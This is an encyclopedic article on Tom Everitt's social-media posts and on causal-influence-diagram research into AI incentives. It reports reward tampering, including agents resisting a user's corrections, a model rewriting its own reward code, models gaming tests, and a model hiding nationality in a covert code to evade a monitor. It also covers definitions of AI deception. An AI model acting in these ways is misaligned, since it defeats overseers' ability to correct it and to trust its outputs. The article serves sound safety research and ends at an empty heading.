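# Tom Everitt's X account and the causal study of AI agents' incentives

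## The account, its author and the ideas behind its posts

Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, posts on X as @tom4everitt. The account presents research that uses causal diagrams, which show what affects what, to work out what an AI system stands to gain from its possible actions. Everitt and various co-authors have used these diagrams to study when a system would tamper with its own reward and, later, what makes something an agent. Since late 2024 Everitt has also posted on Bluesky.

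Everitt's interest in the subject goes back to a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is best known for a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a short biography from those years, lists papers on wireheading (an agent seizing control of its own reward signal), on agents that rewrite their own goals, and on causal decision theory. In a speaker biography for a seminar at University College London, Everitt (2022) described the resulting dissertation as the first PhD thesis devoted entirely to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. By then Everitt was a senior researcher at DeepMind, leading a small team working on causal approaches to AGI safety. In the talk, Everitt argued that computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality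 gives researchers a useful formal language for reasoning about AI risk.

The first papers using the diagrams date from 2019. In late 2020 Everitt and Ryan Carey founded the Causal Incentives Working Group to continue the work. Carey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. According to FHI, the other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto, and the group soon had four papers in AI conferences and journals.

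The group has never been an ordinary DeepMind team. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), listed thirteen members, of whom only Everitt and Jon Richens worked at Google DeepMind. Five were at Oxford and the others at universities in London, New York and Barcelona. The following May, when Everitt presented *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) at a conference, the list again had thirteen names. Two people had left, two had joined from Chalmers and Chicago, and a fourteenth place showed a question mark labelled "You".

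### From X to Bluesky

In May 2026, Everitt's X profile included a pointer to causalincentives.com, the group's website, and a note about switching to Bluesky. No source gives the date of the move. Everitt's earliest Bluesky post on record is from November 27, 2024, so Everitt was still describing the switch as under way about eighteen months later.

The timing fits a wider move from X to Bluesky. Parvini (2024), in *Bluesky has added 1 million new users since Trump's election*, reported that the network had reached 15 million users by mid-November 2024, as some people on X looked for an alternative. In The Transmitter's *Huge influx of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*, one researcher worried that scientists who moved were retreating into the ivory tower, away from the larger public on X. It is unknown whether any of this influenced Everitt.

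No X post by Everitt has a confirmed text and date. The confirmed posts are all from Bluesky and run from November 2024 to November 2025. They give a fair idea of how Everitt presents research now, but not of how the X account read in earlier years.

Fourteen of the Bluesky posts by Everitt (2025) have pictures. Twelve of these belong to three threads, each about a new paper, and the threads follow much the same plan. In the thread from June 4, 2025, for example, Everitt first asks, "Are world models necessary to achieve human-level agents", or is there a short cut that does without them? (A world model is an internal model that can be used to predict the effects of actions on the environment.) In the same post he promises a surprising answer, gives it as a slogan, that agents "are" world models, and links to the paper. The second post restates the result in ordinary words. The third begins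 with "Specifically" and sets out the conditions under which the result holds. Three more posts draw consequences, each under its own short heading. All six went up within about three minutes.

Everitt makes a much stronger claim in the first post than in the third, so a reader who stops after the first sees only the stronger version. The third post is hard for outsiders to follow because he uses terms such as "regret bound" and "goal-conditional policy" without explaining them. The format suits people who already know the field and want to decide whether to open the paper.

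The other two threads vary the plan a little. In April 2025 Everitt again began with a question, asking whether language models try as hard as they could. In December 2024 he first announced that the team was presenting a conference paper that day, then raised a worry about losing control of powerful agents, and then asked whether one can measure how agentic a system is.

### The account among other channels

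No dated source gives a follower count for either account or the number of people who saw a given post, so it is harder to establish how much of the research reaches people through these threads.

The Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers on its web page provides some indirect evidence. A version that runs to 2024 has twenty papers, and Everitt is an author of eighteen. Three of the titles have a link beside them marked "tweet summary" or "tweet thread": the paper on robust agents, *The Reasons that Agents Act* and *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Everitt is an author of all three, so the threads were plausibly posted on @tom4everitt. But the labels don't say who posted the threads, and a co-author may have written any of them.

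Seven other papers have a link marked "summary". Six of them are from 2021 or earlier, while the papers with threads are from 2023 and 2024. Threads seem to have partly replaced other summaries, though only three papers in twenty have one.

To people who want to learn the subject, the group recommends a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The series grew out of the 2023 tutorial and is collective work. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, one of the posts, is signed by seven people, including Ward and Everitt, on behalf of the whole group. At the tutorial, Everitt taught the introduction to causality and a later part on how agents cope with new situations, while Carey and James Fox covered fairness, human control and the definition of an agent.

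DeepMind's safety blog is another outlet, and some of its posts have also appeared on the forums. One of these, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarizes about two years of work. Other DeepMind posts, such as *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* and *Discovering Agents*, each address a single problem and are long enough to build the argument from an example or a definition.

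People outside the group also share the work. Richard Suwandi, a blogger, wrote an explanation of the 2025 paper on world models, and the post advertising it credited @GoogleDeepMind for the paper. A third person then copied that post into *Deepmind 'General agents need world models' paper*, a page on another blog. A reader could follow this chain without coming across Everitt's account.

So the account is one of several ways to find this research, and probably not the one most people use. It is useful because its short summaries come from an author of the paper, soon after publication or on the day of a talk, and link to the rest.

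### Agents, policies and causal diagrams

In a January 2025 Bluesky post, Everitt recommended a piece of work partly for its "pretty CIDs". A CID is a causal influence diagram. Nearly all of this research is based on these diagrams, and reading one requires only a few ideas.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, though Everitt and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2022. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has a very simple policy, while a chess program has a complicated one.

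A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. Carey and colleagues define "cause" in terms of interventions, which set a variable from outside. A causes B if an intervention that changed A would also change B. A causes B directly, relative to the variables in the graph, if this remains true when all the other variables are held fixed.

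Their example is a lawn. Rain affects whether the sprinkler runs, and rain and sprinkler both affect whether the grass is green. Three pieces of information describe the whole system: how often it rains, how often the sprinkler runs given the weather, and how often the grass is green given the other two. Multiplied together, they give the probability of any combination:

P(rain, sprinkler, green) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(green | rain, sprinkler)

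The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that the sprinkler runs on 10% of rainy days and 60% of dry ones. The sprinkler then runs in the rain on 3% of days and in dry weather on 42%. If someone looks out and sees the sprinkler running, the chance of rain is therefore 3 in 45, or about 7%. If they switch the sprinkler on themselves, they learn nothing about the weather, and the chance of rain is still 30%. In the formula, the intervention removes the middle factor, because the weather no longer affects whether the sprinkler runs. In the graph, it removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler.

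Carey and colleagues turn this into an influence diagram by letting an agent control the sprinkler. The agent now chooses the middle factor, P(sprinkler | rain), which had been a fact about the garden. This factor is called the agent's policy. Influence diagrams are much older than this research; the tutorial credits them to Howard and Matheson in 1984. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows also have the causal meaning just described, so one can ask what would happen under an intervention.

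Everitt and colleagues use three types of node, each with its own shape. A square is a decision, where the agent acts. A diamond is a utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Every other node is a chance node, drawn with rounded edges. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

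The group's standard illustration is a system that picks posts for a user in order to win clicks. Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, discusses a version of it from one of the group's early papers, with the user's opinions standing between the system's choice and the clicks. In plain text, with square brackets for the decision, round ones for chance nodes and angle brackets for the utility, the diagram looks like this:

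```
(opinions on file) --> [posts shown] --> (later opinions) --> <clicks>
                             |                                   ^
                             +-----------------------------------+
```

The first arrow means that the system has some information about the user's opinions when it chooses the posts. Its policy is therefore a rule that assigns posts to each possible set of recorded opinions. Two routes lead from the decision to clicks. On the lower route, the system gets clicks by showing posts that suit users as they already are. On the upper route, the posts change the user's opinions, which leads the user to click more or less.

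An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the system must choose between a gardening post and an angry political one, and its goal is to maximize total clicks over today and tomorrow. The gardening post gets an average of 0.3 clicks today and doesn't change the user's opinions, so the average tomorrow is also 0.3. The political post gets only 0.2 today, but it makes the user angrier and easier to predict, which raises tomorrow's average to 0.6. The totals are 0.6 and 0.8, so the optimal policy is to show the political post, even though nobody asked the system to change the user's opinions.

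If we intervene to hold the user's later opinions at what they would have been without the political post, tomorrow's clicks fall back to 0.3. The political post then totals 0.5, which is less than the gardening post's total. The political post's whole advantage came from its effect on the user's opinions.

With different numbers, the gardening post would have won from the start, but the arrows would have been the same. The diagram also depends on who draws it. If that person leaves out the node for later opinions, the diagram no longer shows the troubling route, even though the system behaves as before. With sensibly chosen nodes, though, the arrows are often much easier to work out than the numbers, especially for a system that nobody has built yet. Everitt's early work with the diagrams is largely about how much one can conclude from the arrows alone.

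## Incentives and reward tampering, from 2019

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method for reading incentives off a diagram. The method applies to agents that make a single decision, and identifies which variables such an agent would gain from observing and which it would gain from influencing. The paper's running example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. The best amount depends on the user's physical activity, but the system has only a step count from a fitness tracker. It would gain from observing the activity itself, but not from an estimate of walking distance based entirely on the step count, because the estimate adds no information.

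The system would gain if the user exercised more, or if someone improved the tracker's firmware, since a more accurate step count would lead to better advice. The 2019 definitions counted both as incentives to influence, even though the system in this diagram has no means of doing either. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that, under these definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to bring that about. A pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

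Carey and colleagues therefore proposed two narrower concepts, one for the variables an agent would use its decision to control and one for the variables its decision would respond to. The following year, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged the two preprints into a single framework. It kept the broad concepts from 2019, under their older names from decision analysis, alongside the narrower ones.

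### Four concepts and their tests

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding could raise the agent's expected utility. It has *value of control* if setting it could raise the agent's expected utility, even if the agent has no way to set it. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can gain utility by using its decision to influence that variable.

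The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive over a variable compares the expected utility the agent gets by acting optimally with what it would get if only that variable behaved as though the agent had made some other decision. The agent has the incentive if the two utilities differ under every optimal policy. In the invented example of the two posts, showing the political post earns 0.8 clicks, but it would earn only 0.5 if the user's later opinions were what they would have been after the gardening post. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive over those opinions.

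All this requires numbers. Using the arrows alone requires a rule for when one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. Information can pass along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless a variable on the way is known. Where two arrows point into the same variable, the rule is reversed, and knowing that variable lets information pass. For example, a burglar and an earthquake are unrelated, but either can set off an alarm, so once the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are *d-connected* if information can pass between them by at least one route.

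Some observations, such as the estimated walking distance, are useless by this rule. Removing the arrows from these observations to the decision gives a simpler diagram, the *minimal reduction*, which two of the four tests use. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows.

| Concept | Variables that can have it |
|---|---|
| Value of information | Those not downstream of the decision that are d-connected to a utility the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
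| Response incentive | Those with a directed path to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Value of control | Those with a directed path to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | Those on a directed path from the decision to a utility |

Everitt and colleagues showed that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if a variable that fails it can't have the property, whatever the numbers. It is complete if, for every variable that passes, some numbers give it the property. No test that uses only the arrows can do better. But a pass only means an incentive may exist, so the tests are most useful for ruling incentives out.

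The difference between the concepts matters in another of their examples, a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. If the model has the high school as an input, race has a response incentive, because every optimal policy would make a different prediction for some students if their race, and with it their school, had been different. Race has no value of information in this case, since it adds nothing useful once the school is known. If the university withholds the school from the model, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information. The model would use race if it gained access to it, perhaps through a correlation that nobody had noticed.

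### Redesigning the recommender

In the recommender's diagram, every variable except the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only two variables lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks: the user's later opinions and the clicks themselves. An incentive to influence clicks is what the designers intended. To get rid of the other one, Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective. A separate model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the system maximizes that prediction instead of the actual clicks:

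```
(opinions on file) --> [posts shown] --> (later opinions)
        |                    |
        |                    v
        +----------> <predicted clicks>
```

The posts can still change the user's opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility. With the invented numbers from before, the gardening post gets a predicted 0.3 clicks today and 0.3 tomorrow, for a total of 0.6. The political post gets 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.5, because the model leaves out the change in opinions. The optimal policy now shows the gardening post. The company gets 0.2 fewer real clicks per user as a result, since the political post would have earned 0.8.

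The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose its training data came from users whom earlier political posts had made angry, and it therefore predicted 0.4 clicks today for the political post. The total would rise to 0.7, and the system would show that post after all. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks on each post as if that post were the only one on offer.

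The 2019 preprint applies the same thinking to a system that answers questions. If someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt, and investors trust the answer, a prediction of bankruptcy can cause one. A system that earns reward for correct answers then has an incentive to make such predictions. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong, in which the flip of a biased coin determines what happens to each answer. Either people read it and the system's reward is zero, or nobody reads it and the reward depends on whether it was right. The system can then influence the world only through answers that earn it no reward, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. The drawback is that some answers are never used.

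These analyses depend on a correct diagram. Designers often know much of it, because they choose the objective and what the system can observe, but they may know far less about how posts affect people. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. And the definitions concern optimal policies, so a system that isn't capable enough to find the best strategy may never act on the incentive.

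### Tampering with the reward

Wireheading, the subject of some of Everitt's early papers, is an obvious problem to study with this method. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. They define reward tampering as interfering with the process that produces the reward. This is narrower than reward hacking, which covers any way of getting reward that the designers did not intend, such as exploiting a badly written reward function.

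An agent can tamper with its reward either by changing the reward function itself, which is usually a program on some computer, or by feeding that program false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

The authors illustrate changes to the reward function with a small grid on which an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

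reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *d* and *r* can each be +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be +1 and *r* should be −1. By mistake they start the other way round. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. There are also two squares where the agent can flip the values itself. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, which gives it a reward of 3 per step. By the user's standard, the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

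One remedy is *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. Write S₂, S₃ and so on for the states at later times, and Θ₁, Θ₂, Θ₃ for the reward function at each time. An agent planning at time 1 then maximizes the second of these sums instead of the first:

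```
ordinary agent:     R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + ...
current-RF agent:   R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + ...
```

The agent can affect Θ₂ and Θ₃, but they no longer appear in the sum, and it is too late to affect Θ₁. The agent gains nothing by flipping the value of diamonds if it keeps judging them by the old value.

However, the agent may take into account when it plans that, if its reward function changes, it will later pursue something else. This gives it an incentive to keep its reward function as it is. In the grid, such an agent never flips the values itself, but it avoids the user, who would correct them, and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues count dodging a correction as tampering too. To prevent this, designers can make the agent plan as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the values, and it collects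 the diamond as intended. But this agent plans for a future that may not happen. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents, and in some applications such protection matters more than being easy to correct.

Even then, the result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, others can inspect the function and decide on that basis whether to cooperate with the agent. The second is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function has become.

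Two other remedies let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In *direct learning*, the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact, and what the user says or does as evidence about it. Someone has to specify in advance how the evidence relates to the fact, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to get more evidence, and could go as far as forcibly interrogating the user. In the other remedy, the agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. It must predict what would have happened under that policy, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under it. Both methods can take a lot of computing power.

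The agent can still feed the reward function false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. An ordinary agent covers its whole view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward. Judging the future by the current reward function makes no difference, because the reward function never changes.

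Everitt and colleagues consider two solutions. The reward can depend on everything the agent has seen and done, so that taping up pictures lowers its reward. In the extreme case, the agent is rewarded for only one exact sequence of moves, but then the designers might as well program those moves directly. Alternatively, the reward can depend on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its camera can still keep track of where the real diamond is, because it needs this to predict what it will see once the picture is gone. Designers must then be able to read those beliefs correctly. They must also make sure that the agent is still rewarded for the same thing if the way it represents its beliefs changes.

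The paper's results are arguments about what optimal agents would do, and it contains no experiments with trained agents. It leaves turning the remedies into practical algorithms to later work.

### Ignoring some of the effects

With both the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks and the agent that sticks to its current reward function, the designers pick out something the agent shouldn't use as a tool and calculate the reward as if the agent had not affected it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agent maximizes only the effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this effect, the designers choose a default action, estimate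 how the delicate part would have turned out after it, and score every other action as if the delicate part had turned out that way.

Their simplest example is an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the new objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

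The paper also describes a version in which the agent takes a random action 10% of the time. The agent sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short path. The paper treats this as sensible flexibility, since the agent adapts to what has happened without having caused it on purpose. But the result also shows that the method doesn't require the agent to help the person in the river before going for its ice cream.

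A more realistic test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to do much harm. Stability is hard to prove. In their example of how it could fail, the articles that most interest people with certain views are also the ones that radicalize them, so a recommender could systematically radicalize its users with no incentive to do so.

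When an agent acts over several steps, designers generally can't tell from experiments alone how much of its effect went through a particular path. They also need a simulator or further assumptions, and these are hardest to get when the delicate thing is a person's mind.

### Language models and MONA

By 2024, researchers could look for tampering in language models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. One objection is that many of these rewrites were benign, so the rate of serious tampering would be even lower.

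*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wider problem of reward hacking that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards reinforce earlier actions, so a model can learn to prepare a hack in one step and be rewarded for it in another. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action is reinforced only by the reward for that step. Part of this reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which is meant to keep the model from becoming short-sighted. The model can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

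MONA requires much less knowledge of the diagram than path-specific objectives do. Designers don't have to specify which parts of the world are delicate, because MONA cuts every path from an action to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that the model then has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. The model still has such an incentive over the overseer's present approval, so it has a reason to make an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues describe the redesigned recommender from 2021 as a special case of MONA.

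The paper thanks Everitt, who is not an author, for conversations about applying the diagrams. He was probably referring to this paper when he praised its "pretty CIDs" on Bluesky in January 2025, since it came out that month and contains diagrams of this kind.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

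In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone. It summarized the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then rejected the English one. To confirm that nationality was the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

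The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes it. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

The third setting is closest to the tampering paper. On a small grid, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

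MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. One variant of the loan task based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The hidden code came back, because the approval now depended on outcomes and the summary could steer the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems wise without checking how it turns out.

Training with MONA gives up some ability. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. MONA also doesn't rule out hacks that take only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring first for the systems of early 2025. They intended MONA for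 later systems whose plans people can no longer reliably check.

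## Defining agents, intentions and goals, 2022 to 2024

The tests for incentives start from a diagram in which the modeller has already decided which parts of a system are agents. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a case where a reasonable-looking choice gives the wrong answer. In an actor-critic system, a common design for learning from reward, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If the modeller treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its objective, the graphical test shows no instrumental control incentive over the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole clearly acts to influence both.

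*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, proposes an experiment to replace the modeller's guess. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

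### Finding the agent by experiment

The paper's example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. Otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Right is therefore the better choice. Left would be better if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the mouse slipped three times out of four.

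An ordinary causal graph has no place for these "ifs". *Discovering Agents* therefore adds a second node for each variable, which stands for its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The result is a mechanised causal graph. Here the mechanisms are in the top row, and all the nodes have round brackets because nobody has yet worked out which is a decision and which is a utility:

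```
   +===================================+
   v                                   |
(policy) <-------- (ice)         (cheese odds)
   |                 |                 |
   v                 v                 v
(choice) ------> (position) -----> (cheese)
```

If someone picks up the mouse once and puts it on the right-hand square, they change a variable, and the mouse's policy stays the same. If they make the ice more slippery in every round, they change a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about and adapt to.

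The experimenter first finds the arrows by holding every node fixed except two, changing one of the two, and checking whether the other changes. Changing the cheese odds from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow from the cheese odds to the policy. Making the mouse slip most of the time has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from the ice to the policy.

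The next step is finding out which of these things the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter hands out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. No such test can remove the arrow from the cheese odds, because the cheese has no further effects in this graph. But that arrow disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, since adapting would then be pointless.

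An arrow that passes both checks is a *terminal edge*, drawn here as a double line. It runs from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism, so the procedure labels the cheese as the utility, the choice as the decision and the position as an ordinary chance node.

The procedure finds two agents with different utilities in the actor-critic system. This explains the mistake in the single-agent diagram but doesn't provide a replacement, because the test for instrumental control incentives covers only one agent. When modelled with fewer variables, the same system can appear as a single agent that does have an incentive to influence the world and the reward. So the number of agents depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

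The method also exposes a problem with the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks. If its model of users comes from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions and therefore the policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to influence them. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the earlier graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows. This seriously limits their use for systems that learn from data about people.

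Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another fails when a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, and the procedure then merges them into one agent.

### What counts as adapting

A thermostat will not change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, for many systems that learn from reward, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

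In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Carey, who was not an author, questioned the paper's definition of an agent. To apply it to a physical system, someone must first sort the system's variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, and decide what counts as a policy. Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy, or whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. Carey thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

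Everitt agreed that the method needs this division of variables, but pointed to an appendix that derives it from a game played many times. He replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and so gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested a narrower class of "proper agents" that can adapt by themselves, as people can without further evolution, but called his thoughts on this half-developed.

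The reply addresses the problem of how to divide variables when the same situation recurs often. It is less convincing about the reflex and the ant, because almost anything that evolution or engineers have shaped can inherit agency in this way. Everitt also wrote in the discussion that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms existed. Clarifying concepts is a more modest aim than discovering agents from data, and the paper comes closer to achieving it.

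### Intention and deception

Knowing an agent's utility is not enough to tell which of its effects on the world it intended. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) count an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

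People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The formal definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes, Y, and compares the agent's policy with an alternative:

```
expected utility of the actual policy
    ≤ expected utility of the alternative policy,
      if the outcomes in Y were as the actual policy would make them
```

Y must be as small as possible, containing only outcomes that contributed to the choice. The definition also depends on what the agent believes. For example, a man who sets out to kill his uncle but accidentally runs him over on the way, without knowing it is him, did not intend that death.

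Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. This is also the test for an instrumental control incentive, but that concept concerns what optimal policies would gain from influencing a variable, while intention concerns why an agent chose the policy it has.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues had already used the idea to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted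 differently on observing that it was false.

Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, and must defend or retreat. An enemy sees what the army does and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Since the army is usually strong, the enemy does best to attack only if it retreats. A weak army therefore gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends.

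If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would prefer to retreat, which would earn it 3 points. So it defends in order to prevent an attack. The enemy acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, but the army knows it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

Sahbane and colleagues tried two remedies for deception in small simulated games. The first, a path-specific objective, removed the deceiver's incentive to influence the other agent at all. It worked in the war game, but in a second game, where an agent could earn points only by passing on information, the agent learned nothing useful. The second remedy replaced any deceptive policy with a safe one and led to the best honest policy in both games. However, it checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

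### Testing intentions from behaviour

Because nobody can directly inspect what a language model believes or wants, Ward and colleagues propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour. It checks whether the agent does something else when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

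They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, one agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

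The team then tested GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple".

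A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. The mention may instead have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

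In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Any change to a prompt can have this problem, including the one about the ambulance. The examples are individual conversations, so they illustrate the definition but don't measure how often GPT-4 has a given intention.

### Why robust agents need causal models

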